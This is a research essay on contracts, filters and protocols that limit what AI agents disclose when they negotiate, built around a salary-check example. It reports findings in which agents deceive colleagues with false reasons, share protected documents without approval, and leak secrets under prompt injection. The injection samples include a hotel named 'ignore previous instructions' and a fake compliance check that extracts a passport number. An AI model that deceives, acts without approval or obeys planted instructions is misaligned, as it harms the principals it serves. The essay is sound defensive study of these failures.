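How much a fixed format reduces usefulness depends on the task. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that planned trips with outside agents. One filter converted incoming messages into fields with permitted values, such as a standard, deluxe or suite room, and replaced hotel names with labels. Another made the user's data less precise before the assistant received it, for example by changing a home address to "the Paris area" and an exact age to "adult".

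Using both filters reduced the share of successful attempts to extract private data from GPT-5 from 89% to 8%. GPT-5 still covered about 96% of what the trips required, compared with 97% before, although coverage for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91% to 87%. The loss of precision did little harm because planning a trip rarely requires someone's exact age, but it could matter more for a salary offer, which eventually needs an exact number.

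The filter on incoming messages alone cut successful attacks to 21%, even though it didn't restrict what the assistant sent. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing the persuasive language that attackers relied on. But their formats had between 112 and 217 fields. Even if every field were a yes or no, one message could carry at least 112 bits, so a structured format can still leak a lot.

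*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower format. The application lists the permitted disclosures in advance, and the system picks the least risky one that is sufficient for the task. The researchers ran 600 trials with three small language models and measured how much better an attacker could guess private facts by reading the agents' internal messages as well as the public result. The attacker's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when the agents shared freely and by 3.5 points when they used the list. The agents also completed more tasks with the list (57%, compared with 37%), perhaps because short, standard messages are easier for small models to use.

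The list was less successful when a task needed evidence derived from private data. In 400 such cases, agents using the list exposed forbidden information 4% of the time and completed 68% of tasks, compared with 58% and 87% when they shared freely. Xu and colleagues then tried a version that kept a running leakage budget and passed difficult cases to a trusted intermediary, which did the private calculation and returned only an authorized result. With this version, the agents exposed forbidden information in 1.6% of cases and completed 80% of tasks. In the salary check, a relay serves as the intermediary.

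### How disclosure builds up in long conversations

Agents that talk freely have no fixed list of results, so researchers have to measure what the agents disclose during the conversation. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) paired agents that each held a user's personal details and gave them tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. They counted a leak when an agent shared a detail inappropriate for that recipient.

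Lengthening the conversation from one turn to six roughly tripled the leakage from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. When the model was instructed to protect private information, the increase was about 50%. Leakage barely changed for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and rose by 40% for a Llama model of similar size. The effect of length therefore depended heavily on the model, although Sharma and colleagues conclude that leakage compounds with length. For almost every model, leakage per turn was highest in the first or second turn.

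*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) found a similar pattern over 20 turns. Agents had disclosed an average of 0.02 protected values after one turn, 0.24 after three, 0.25 after five and 0.35 after 20. Stopping after five turns would have prevented only about 28% of the disclosures, so a limit on length is a weak substitute for a limit on format. Agents disclosed the protected value in 26% of turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of turn. A schema with no way to ask for confirmation would block such requests.

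Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether an observer could work out a secret by combining messages that didn't state it. They checked about 179,000 messages and combinations of messages and found no confirmed case. This is consistent with the six-question attack on the salary check, because their conversations followed scripts for ordinary turns, such as handing over work or justifying a decision, and nobody chose each question to halve the remaining possibilities. An employer that can choose its questions can carry out this attack even if the candidate's agent makes no mistakes, because the schema permits all six answers.

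## Purpose: limiting what a result may be used for

After the salary check, the employer's agent has one word, "overlap". The contract's purpose term lets the agent use that word to schedule an interview, but not store it for later salary negotiations.

The ban on storing the answer matters because the answer stays useful. If the employer considers the same candidate a year later for a senior post with a higher limit, it could use the old answer to make a lower offer, as could another recruiter.

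A program can enforce the output schema by inspecting each message before it leaves the relay, but inspection can't enforce the purpose, because the message is the same whatever the employer later does with it. Any misuse happens on the employer's computers or in a recruiter's thinking, where the candidate's agent can't see it.

### Purpose limitation in law

European law has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, traces the rule to a 1973 Council of Europe resolution. Under that resolution, companies were not to use stored personal information for purposes other than the original one without proper authorisation. A 1981 treaty, Convention 108, made this a general principle of data protection.

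The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. In the Working Party's view, an organisation must settle these purposes by the time it collects the data. Agents using an interaction contract likewise agree on the purposes before they exchange data. The regulation also makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complies. This helps the candidate, who could rarely prove misuse from outside the organisation.

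However, the GDPR protects only natural persons. It covers the candidate's answer but not the employer's limit of 100,000, so the contract needs its own purpose term to stop the candidate from telling other applicants what "overlap" implies about that limit. The EU is revising the regulation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that would keep the current definition of personal data.

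### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information for its setting, rather than as secrecy. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. A diagnosis flows appropriately from a patient to a doctor. If the doctor sends it to the patient's employer, the subject and the type of information are the same, but the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

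In the salary check, the relay sends the hiring team one fact about the candidate, on condition that the team uses it only to decide whether to interview. Forwarding the answer to another company creates a new flow with a new recipient, but if the team uses the answer to set the offer, there is no new flow and the only violation is of the condition. A contract based on this theory therefore has to write the purpose into the transmission principle.

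*AgentPrivArena* (2026) turns the theory into a test for each item an agent sends. An item passes if the recipient has a legitimate reason to receive that fact about that person, given the task and the channel. The recipient's job title or request is evidence of such a reason but isn't conclusive. A separate test excludes even harmless items if the message would serve its purpose without them. If an employer's agent asked for the exact minimum, sending it would fail both tests, because the interview decision doesn't require it. But these tests apply when the agent sends the message, so they can't detect what the recipient does with it later.

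### Purposes that software can read

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a web standard in 2002, was an early attempt to let software compare purposes. A website declared its practices in a fixed format, with codes for purposes such as telemarketing, and the visitor's browser compared the declaration with the visitor's preferences.

P3P failed largely because browsers could read a declaration but couldn't check whether it was true. Internet Explorer, the main browser to rely on P3P, blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable declaration, so sites had a reason to publish whatever text it would accept. In 2010, Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in the declarations of 11,176 of 33,139 websites. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid text to avoid the blocking. Google's declaration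 began "This is not a P3P policy!", and Internet Explorer accepted it because it ignored codes it didn't recognise. Few other browsers supported P3P, sites risked little by making false declarations, and W3C retired the standard in 2018.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), another W3C standard, can describe permissions, prohibitions and duties in detail. In an example from *Extending the W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary* (2026), a clinic in Leipzig lets an institute in Koblenz use an X-ray image. The permission names the image, both organisations and the action. It also requires the purpose to be medical, rehabilitation or nursing research and the legal basis to be consent. The example leaves out the obligations that German law imposes, although ODRL could state them as duties.

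The salary contract could take the same form. It would permit the employer to use the answer for the interview decision, prohibit storing or forwarding it, and require the employer to delete it. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) calls rules of this kind usage control. Unlike access control, which is a one-time decision about who can see what, usage control sets each party's rights and duties for as long as the data exists.

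Two agents also need to tell whether their terms conflict. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) treats the consumer's request as a second policy and compares it with the provider's before any data moves. But Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues point out that the ODRL standard doesn't define how to compare them. For example, the same operator can refer to a moment or a length of time, so two programs could disagree about whether a storage limit has passed.

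### How data spaces agree on a usage policy

ODRL is now the de facto standard for usage terms in European data spaces, according to *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) developed the rules for negotiating those terms, and the Eclipse Dataspace Working Group now maintains them as the *Dataspace Protocol*.

In IDSA's *Specification*, a consumer requests a dataset on the terms of a published offer. The provider can accept or propose different terms, and the consumer can respond with its own. Once they agree, the provider sends the complete agreement, the consumer confirms it, and the provider confirms in return. The data becomes available only after these steps. If the two sides' records of the negotiation differ, they have to start again.

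Catena-X's *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange v1.0.0*, a standard for the car industry's data space, requires every usage policy in a provider's catalogue to include a purpose. One predefined purpose lets a company analyse quality data to find affected components, and notify the customers or suppliers concerned. The agreement contains only a short code for this purpose, and a comment in the shared schema gives its legal meaning.

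The software checks some terms against digital credentials, such as a company's proof that it has accepted Catena-X's governance rules. But Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies in Catena-X* explains that the software doesn't check purposes this way, and the consumer only has to consent to them. This is still stronger than P3P, because an identifiable company has accepted a binding agreement with a particular provider. However, the negotiation can't show whether the company will use the data only for the agreed purpose.

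### When an agent handles the data

Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Subjects, Not Authors* that connectors, the programs that negotiate and control these transfers, enforce much less than the agreements contain. A connector allows or blocks a transfer, but it doesn't alter the data, and its control ends once the data has left. If an agreement requires the data to be anonymised before release and deleted after thirty days, the connector does neither.

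Lee and Lee think this was tolerable when the recipient was an ordinary application written by an organisation that the provider could sue. An AI agent has no legal personality. Its principal can create and destroy it at will, and it can use unexpected tools or pass work to agents the provider doesn't know about. The agent handling the data isn't a party to the agreement that the company signed. An ODRL policy can name an agent as a party, but this doesn't make the agent legally responsible.

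IDSA proposes giving each agent a credential that links it to a legally liable organisation and states its permitted purposes. Any agents the agent delegates to would inherit those limits (Turkmayali, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments*), but there is no agreed specification yet for declaring such delegation. Lee and Lee would instead check every action against the agreement. In their tests, this added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or one second to a fifty-step plan.

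They also tested a gateway that removes protected data before the model can read it. In 105 cases, a trade certificate included company identities that the agreement protected. These identities reached the model every time when only the prompt mentioned the duty to protect them, and never when the gateway was used. But the gateway worked only on named fields, so it missed protected values in all seven further cases where they appeared elsewhere, such as in free text. A gateway like this could block a raw salary figure, but it couldn't control how the employer uses "overlap", which the contract allows the employer to receive.

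A purpose term also depends on definitions outside the agreement. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits, six of which only moved a protected field to a less sensitive category. All six gave agents access the system had refused before, although the text of the agreement hadn't changed. Similarly, if someone moved "pay negotiation" under "interview planning" in a shared vocabulary, the employer could use the answer in ways the candidate never accepted.

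Lee and Lee would therefore let agents draft terms and definitions but require a human to approve them before publication. In the salary check, the agents could also hash the definitions together with the contract, so neither side could change them without the other noticing.

### Attaching limits to each disclosure

Minimum-Necessary Communication (*MNC*), whose narrow message format cut leakage in earlier tests, also limits what happens after a message arrives. Xu and colleagues attach a contract c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ) to each disclosure. For the salary check, the contract might read as follows.

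| Part | What it limits | Value in the salary check |
|---|---|---|
| p | Purpose | Deciding whether to interview |
| r | Recipient | The employer's scheduling agent |
| F | Permitted fields | The one-word answer |
| ℓ | Lifetime | Seven days |
| φ | Where the answer may go next, including logs | Nowhere |
| μ | Whether the agent may store it in memory | No |

A program called a reference monitor checks every message, tool call, log entry and memory access against these limits. Anything an agent derives from the answer must have the same limits or tighter ones, so F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ and μ′ ≤ μ. If the scheduling agent writes a note that the candidate is "within budget", it can't forward the note either.

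Xu and colleagues tested these limits by keeping a message's wording fixed and attempting four forbidden uses: forwarding it, writing it to an outside log, storing it in long-term memory, and retrieving it after it expired. The table shows the results alongside the leakage measured in the 600 trials described earlier.

| System | Attacker's gain from internal messages, in percentage points | Forbidden later uses that succeeded |
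|---|---|---|
| Agents share freely | 32.6 | 97.6% |
| Fixed short messages only | 3.5 | 95.4% |
| Reference monitor only | 24.6 | 0.8% |
| *MNC*, with both | 3.5 | 0.4% |

Short messages reduced leakage as much as the full system did, but they stopped almost none of the later misuse. The monitor alone stopped nearly all the later misuse but left most of the leakage. An interaction contract therefore needs limits on both format and use. *MNC* delivered 99.6% of the permitted messages, so it rarely interfered with legitimate work.

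These results depend on the monitor controlling every channel, which is much easier inside one system than between a candidate and an employer. The employer would have to run the monitor and prove it was doing so, perhaps with an enclave and remote attestation. The protection would end once the answer left the monitored system, for example when a recruiter read it on a screen.

A monitor can also observe all four forbidden uses. Xu and colleagues didn't test a case where a permitted recipient reads the answer within the time limit, for the stated purpose, and then lets it influence another decision. The best protection is probably to turn the purpose into restrictions that software can check. For example, the employer could give the answer only to an agent that can write to the interview calendar but can't access the system that sets offers.

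### Vague purposes and compatible further use

All of these methods need a purpose that is clear enough to apply. The Article 29 Working Party wants it detailed enough to show which uses it includes and which it doesn't. It says "marketing purposes" and "future research" will usually be too vague without more detail. "Recruitment" would be too broad for the salary check, since it covers both arranging an interview and setting the pay. "Deciding whether to interview this candidate for this vacancy" is much better. But the Working Party also warns that long, legalistic descriptions can hide the real purpose behind disclaimers.

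A new use of data may be lawful even if nobody listed it at the start. Under the GDPR, organisations judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one must consider the link between the two, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. The Working Party notes that legislators banned incompatible uses rather than requiring compatible ones, apparently to leave some flexibility.

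Suppose the employer wants to count how many candidates got "no overlap", to see whether its pay is too low. The regulation treats statistical uses as compatible, provided there are suitable safeguards. It is less clear whether using the answer to consider the candidate for a similar vacancy is compatible, though the candidate might welcome it. Using the answer to set the candidate's pay is probably incompatible. That use is also closely linked to recruitment, but it could cost the candidate money and would defeat the reason for limiting the purpose. In Britain, under the *Data protection and privacy* part of a 2025 Act, compatibility doesn't by itself make processing lawful.

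A program that compares purpose codes can't make these judgments. The contract can avoid most of them by banning every use it doesn't list, which is stricter than the law. The employer would then need permission even to count its results, but its agent could ask the candidate's agent in seconds.

### When a model has already used the answer

The employer can still benefit from the word "overlap" after deleting it, because its agent may already have written interview notes or ranked the candidates, and the notes or ranking can preserve what the answer revealed.

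Instructions given after the model has read the data are weak protection. Lee and Lee made 895 hostile requests to models whose context (the text a model works from) already contained protected values. The models revealed a value in 52 of their final answers, and in 27 of those they quoted the value while refusing to share it.

Memory can make this worse. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), agents that remembered earlier sessions brought up personal details from them, which users often confirmed. The agents then recorded the users' reactions in memory, and rough hints became exact values. An employer's agent could do the same by mentioning that 100,000 seems to suit the candidate and waiting for a correction.

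The inheritance rule in *MNC* is meant to cover notes and summaries, but a language model doesn't record which parts of its context influenced each sentence. To be safe, the system would have to give everything the model writes the strictest limits of anything it has read. An agent that worked for long enough could end up unable to send anything.

A simpler solution is to use a separate agent for the interview decision. It receives the answer, returns only "invite" or "don't invite", and then shuts down. Another agent, which never receives the answer, negotiates the pay.

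Even then, if the employer invites only candidates whose result was "overlap", the invitation reveals the result. If the employer entered its true limit, this doesn't change its best first offer. But when the senior post opens a year later, the employer can still infer from the interview record that the candidate would have accepted 100,000. The employer could make that inference less reliable by also interviewing people who never took the check, as long as its records don't show who did.

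## Policy: rules on what an agent may say

The disclosure policy governs the messages the agents send each other before the final answer, for example to ask whether a figure includes bonuses. Any of these messages could give away the 92,000. The output schema covers only the final answer, and the purpose term covers only what the employer does with it. The candidate's agent might have a disclosure policy like this.

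| Information | Who may receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications and work history | The employer's agent | At any time |
| The minimum of 92,000 | The relay only | Once both sides have accepted the contract |
| Payslips | The employer's agent | If the candidate approves first |
| A rival job offer | Nobody | Never |

Agents can complete their task and still break their policy, for example by closing a deal but leaking someone's budget ceiling. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores task success and harm separately. It has 124 tasks in which agents for several people work together, each with its owner's files, tools and consent rules.

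A principal can put the policy in the agent's prompt, train the model to protect private information, or place a filter outside the model. A prompt is easy to write and change, but the model may not follow it. Training takes more work and makes the model more likely to follow the policy, but doesn't guarantee it. A filter works even when the model makes a mistake, but only if someone wrote a rule for that kind of mistake.

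### What instructions achieve

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested instructions in 200 negotiations, each with three to seven agents. In one, a solar company, a power utility, a regulator and an environmental group negotiate a plan to add renewable power to the grid. The solar company's secret is that its investors will pull out unless it gets a connection within 24 months.

In one version, the agents had no information about which of their facts were sensitive. In the other, the system prompt listed the facts they must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing them. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each private fact, fully or in part.

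| Model | Private facts leaked, no instruction | Private facts leaked, explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The instruction lowered leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. GPT-5 fully revealed 10% of its private facts without the instruction and 5% with it, while Claude Opus 4.1 revealed about 10% either way.

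These negotiations are hard because the private facts are directly relevant to the solution. With the instruction, agents running GPT-4 all accepted the same proposal in 9% of cases, and agents running Claude Opus 4.1 or Llama 4 Maverick never did. Juneja and colleagues conclude that agents face a tradeoff between privacy and completing the task. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally satisfied the most requirements, so a more capable model may be able to do better on both.

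Stricter wording had a much larger effect in a simulated company. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had agents for four employees decide over Slack who would do each of two tasks. Alice and Carol have each told a colleague in confidence that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them. Bob can only do the first task, and either Alice or Carol has to join him. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for concrete reasons.

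The researchers ran seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, with three versions of the system prompt. One didn't mention confidentiality. A medium version barred agents from disclosing or alluding to private messages or feelings in a shared channel. The strict version extended this ban to direct messages and required that nobody reading all of an agent's posts be able to work out its employee's private views, even from what it avoided saying. It also warned that even a word like "personal" reveals too much. They tested each version on 140 agents, counting Alice's and Carol's in every run.

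| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Gave a false reason | Gave a true but misleading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% |

The secret became safer, but more agents deceived their colleagues. Some claimed that Alice was well prepared for the second task when she had written that she wasn't. Ordering agents never to lie didn't help, as 30 of 100 made false claims when the strict prompt included that order and 28 when it didn't. The work also suffered. Under the medium instruction, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, mostly because neither Alice's agent nor Carol's would give way.

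Agents that disclosed the secret under the medium instruction usually understood at first what they had to protect. In their last check before posting, though, they tended to look for names and not for what a reader could infer. For example, an agent might write in a channel Bob reads that "the pairing" on the first task was the problem, and conclude that it had kept the secret.

The instructions also protected some secrets better than others. Alice's lack of preparation came up in the same private conversation as her wish to avoid Bob, yet 16% of agents disclosed their employee's lack of preparation even under the strict prompt, compared with 12% under the medium one. They seem to have treated it as ordinary work information. An agent can also reveal something by refusing to explain itself. In 19 of 82 runs with the strict prompt, the chairing agent considered whether both women were avoiding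 Bob, so the 1% figure understates what the others could work out.

Instructions helped much more here than in *MAGPIE*, partly because the two studies counted different things. Juneja and colleagues counted every private fact and included hints, while Taraz and colleagues counted whether an agent identified Bob as the problem. The *MAGPIE* agents also needed their private facts to find a solution, whereas Alice's agent could offer another excuse or let the deadline pass. The models in the Slack experiment were also about a year newer. But only the confidentiality wording changed between that experiment's three versions, so for these models at least, it matters a great deal whether a policy spells out what counts as a hint.

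### The price of one sentence

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures what the principal loses from a leak, which neither experiment shows. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios ranging from hotel refunds to salaries. A fixed program makes the counterparty's offers. It opens with a poor offer, concedes part of the remaining gap after each rejection, and accepts any proposal within its own limit. If the agent states its principal's reservation value, the program offers exactly that and makes no further concessions. Liu can therefore run the same negotiation with and without the disclosing sentence and compare the results.

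The measure is surplus, (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the agreed value, r is the reservation value and v* is the best value that an agent could reach without breaking its duties. Our candidate's r is 92,000, so if v* is 100,000, a salary of 97,600 gives a surplus of 0.70.

A simple rule-based agent averaged a surplus of 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's reservation value and changed nothing else, its surplus fell to zero because every deal was now exactly at that value. In the salary example, that sentence would cost the candidate 5,600 a year. Two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, lost about 0.3, or roughly 2,500 a year, in cases where they reached a deal with and without the sentence and hadn't already revealed their reservation value themselves. They had less surplus to lose because they were worse negotiators to begin with.

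This is close to a worst case, since current language models often fail to exploit a reservation value they have learned. But an employer could easily give its agent that rule. The benchmark also leaves out some leaks, such as paraphrases and limits that the counterparty could infer from a series of offers.

Across 17 open-weight models, agents stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal that broke it. This is less surprising given that, in the example prompt Liu prints, the principal forbids any deal beyond the limit and any mention of an inheritance, but doesn't say that the limit itself is secret, which a person would probably assume.

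Liu then tried three remedies on Qwen3.5 9B. In the table, a faithful success means the agent reached the right outcome without breaching the principal's limit, authority or confidences.

| Remedy | Negotiations with a confidential disclosure | Negotiations ending in a deal | Faithful successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 59% | 30% |
| Checklist of the agent's duties | 49% | 55% | 30% |
| Strict secrecy prompt | 35% | 26% | 23% |
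| Program that blocks unauthorised deals | 57% | 54% | 33% |

The strict prompt, from Li and Shi's work on loyalty, tells the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger and to refuse requests without naming the subject. It reduced disclosures by about a third but more than halved the number of deals. The program nearly eliminated unauthorised agreements but had no useful effect on disclosure, because it checked the agent's actions and not its messages.

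### Training an agent to keep secrets

Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Loyal Agents*, 2026) trained three small models to answer a counterparty without giving it an advantage. Each model wrote eight replies per situation. A separate model played the counterparty. Without access to the private facts, it guessed them from each reply, then wrote its next message. Another model scored the reply's usefulness, U, and its leakage, L, both from 0 to 1. The reward was U − 0.5L, and training increased the probability of replies whose reward was above their group's average.

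L gives more weight to more damaging facts. Suppose the candidate wants to protect their minimum (weight 3), a deadline for accepting another job (weight 2) and a dislike of commuting (weight 1). A reply that reveals the deadline and hints at the minimum might score 1 for the deadline, 0.33 for the minimum and 0 for the commute. L is then (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1 + 0)/6, or about 0.5. If the reply's usefulness is 0.67, the reward is 0.42.

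| Model | Leakage before | Leakage with a loyalty prompt | Leakage after training | Usefulness before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 58% | 54% | 19% | 52%, 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 19% | 6% | 58%, 63% |
| Marin 8B | 57% | 57% | 13% | 51%, 62% |

The loyalty prompt was an instruction to think through what to protect before replying. It halved Llama's leakage but had almost no effect on the other two models. Training reduced leakage in all three and made their replies more useful. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19% with no special training or prompt.

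Training against an opponent that tries to infer the secrets seems to reduce leakage. When Huang and colleagues removed the inference step and scored replies directly against the list of private facts, leakage rose by 23 percentage points. Most of the improvement carried over to a different opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike the Slack agents, the trained models didn't replace disclosure with deception. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, about the same as before training.

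Most of the remaining leaks happen when a trained agent makes a legitimate request and then adds a fact nobody asked for to support it. For example, a candidate's agent might ask for an early interview and mention that another firm wants an answer by Friday.

Results will probably be weaker in practice, for two reasons. Huang and colleagues scored one reply at a time, which would miss small leaks that could add up over a long negotiation. They also built the dataset so that the agent never needed to reveal a private fact to do its job, which makes it much easier than *MAGPIE*. The dataset leaves out cases where the law requires disclosure, such as an immigration application that must list earlier visa refusals. A model that has learned to withhold damaging facts could cause serious trouble in those cases.

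### A filter on each side of the agent

Counterparties can also persuade an agent to break its policy. In Liu's tests, the most effective tactic was to plant an instruction in a message. For example, Gemma 4 12B disclosed a customer's passport number and home address in response to a fake "automated compliance check" requesting both. Such instructions raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points on average, while false urgency and invented legal limits had almost no effect.

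The two filters, or "firewalls", that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested on travel assistants are meant to withstand this kind of pressure. The first handles incoming messages in three steps.

1. A language model translates the message into a fixed list of fields. "About 145 euros a night, from the 15th to the 18th of March" becomes a price and two dates.
2. An ordinary program checks each field against the list. A price has to be a number, for example, and a date has to be a date. The program deletes everything else.
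3. The program replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". It puts the real names back when the assistant replies.

An attacker might fool the translating model, but the program in the second step would still remove anything that isn't on the list. If a recruiter wrote that the candidate must name the lowest salary they would accept today or lose the job, the candidate's agent would receive none of it unless the list had a field for such demands.

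The second filter handles the user's own data. When the assistant looks up a record, another language model first rewrites it according to rules for that kind of task. It might replace a list of medicines with "has a food allergy" and remove a spending history. The rewriting model sees only the record and the rules, so the counterparty's messages can't influence it. Because the assistant receives only the rewritten record, the counterparty can't persuade it to reveal the details that were removed.

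A language model wrote both sets of rules from example conversations. It based the fields for incoming messages only on honest conversations, because an attacker's questions might have led it to add a field such as a full medical history. It based the data rules on attacks as well, which showed what attackers ask for.

The researchers tried 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. Privacy attacks were attempts to get personal data, and security attacks were attempts to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, for example by choosing a house $35,000 over budget. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in travel planning.

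| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% |
| Data filter only | 29% | 31% |
| Message filter only | 21% | 1% |
| Both | 8% | 3% |

Across all three areas, using both filters together cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 85% to 10%, and of security attacks from 60% to 3%. Privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded 17% of the time, down from 73%. The filters mostly didn't make the plans worse. GPT-5's travel plans received slightly higher ratings with the filters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans covered 96% of the trip requirements, up from 83%, perhaps because the filters removed distractions.

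Reducing detail prevented privacy attacks far better than allowing or blocking each item. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared their design with a filter that passed on items in full if they were relevant to the task and blocked the rest. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time against the filter and 5.5% of the time against their design. Both did worst on items the task needed, where attacks succeeded 76% and 24% of the time, respectively.

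Most of the remaining privacy failures came from rules that allowed too much detail. The assistant told an insurer about "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Several vague facts can also identify someone when combined, but the data filter treats each fact separately. The message filter can't detect a well-formed lie, such as a false price. It may even make the lie harder to spot, since it removes pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. It also can't determine whether the user needs the extra insurance on offer.

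### Fixed rules or judgement in context

Fixed rules are predictable, and people can check them. The candidate can read the rule about payslips, test it before the agent contacts anyone, and expect the same result every time. The employer can check that a filter is running the agreed rules, for example by remote attestation. A system can also require proof of compliance before each action. Neither side can inspect the other agent's judgement in this way.

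Judgement is also least reliable under pressure. In the Slack experiment, 20 agents noted in their private reasoning that a claim was false before making it, and 18 of them then argued the doubt away, which a fixed program cannot do. In Liu's benchmark, the careful rule-based agent achieved faithful success in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model. However, that comparison favours rules because the agent's author knew how the benchmark labelled its sensitive documents, an advantage that nobody writing rules for real negotiations has.

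The main argument for judgement is that rules also block disclosures that would help. In one of Liu's scenarios, a man has a $5,450 hospital bill, and the hospital takes 55% off for low-income patients who can prove what they earn. A rule against sharing financial documents would cost him a discount of about $3,000. The learned rules in the firewall experiment let an assistant mention allergies when booking a trip but not when looking for a home. This is usually sensible, but someone with a severe mould allergy would want the landlord to know.

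Rules also miss disclosures that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A filter that searches outgoing messages for "92,000" will let through "a little over ninety". Under contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and why, which suggests that a longer list of banned facts can't fully solve this problem. A capable model can often recognise disclosures that the rules miss, but the Slack agents that checked only for names show that it may not.

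The agent can sometimes avoid the choice by asking its principal. The man with the hospital bill tells his agent to ask before it shares his payslips, so he can approve the disclosure that earns him the discount. Asking takes time, and a principal who gets too many requests may approve them without reading them. In 2% to 23% of Liu's negotiations, agents agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without getting the approval they needed.

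It therefore seems best to set fixed rules for the few secrets that a principal can name in advance and that would do serious damage if leaked, and to let the agent use its judgement on the rest and ask for approval when it is unsure. The salary figure belongs in the first group. During the check, the agent that writes the messages doesn't need access to it, because the candidate's own software can send the 92,000 straight to the relay. Once the two sides start to negotiate pay, the agent needs the minimum, and the candidate has to rely on the agent's prompt and training to keep it from revealing the figure.

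## Protocols for agreeing terms between agents

Before the candidate's software can send the 92,000 directly to a relay, the two agents have to find each other, agree on a contract and confirm that they have accepted the same one. A protocol specifies the messages they send to do this and their order.

Without such rules, even honest agents can do a simple task badly. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had AI agents schedule meetings between a professor and students. With one student and GPT-5.4 on both sides, the agents booked the meeting in all ten runs but sent an average of 162 messages when a few would have been enough. After booking, they kept acknowledging each other's messages and often passed on their internal reasoning. When the professor's agent handled several students in one shared context, it sometimes sent them updates about other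 students' meetings. If the agents hold secret salary figures, each unnecessary message could reveal one.

Chugh and colleagues propose adding software that enforces rules for each kind of task. For example, an agent that receives a proposal would have to accept it or make a counter-proposal.

### The stages of an exchange

A protocol for an interaction contract has to cover eight stages.

| Stage | What happens in the salary check | What happens if it stops here |
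|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agents find each other and a relay they can both use | Each side may know the other was interested |
| Proposal | One agent sends the contract | No contract exists, and no figure has moved |
| Acceptance | Both agents sign the same text | No contract exists until both have signed |
| Input | Each agent sends its figure to the relay | The relay deletes any figure it has received |
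| Computation | The relay compares the figures | Both agents get the same failure message |
| Output check | The relay checks the result against the output schema | Both agents get the failure message instead of the result |
| Record | The relay signs a receipt | The agents have the answer but less evidence of how the relay got it |
| Closure | The relay deletes the inputs and everyone discards the session's keys | A time limit closes the session anyway |

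Either side can back out before the input stage without revealing its figure. A side that backs out later depends on the relay to delete its figure. Neither side can take back the answer once the relay has sent it, and the purpose term still applies after the session closes.

An employer could also stop a session late as a tactic. If failed sessions don't count towards the one-session limit, it could read the answer, report a fault and run the check again with a different figure. The contract should therefore count a session as used once the relay starts comparing. If a real fault then prevents the answer from arriving, the relay can resend it without accepting new figures, so it must keep the one-word answer until both agents confirm they have it.

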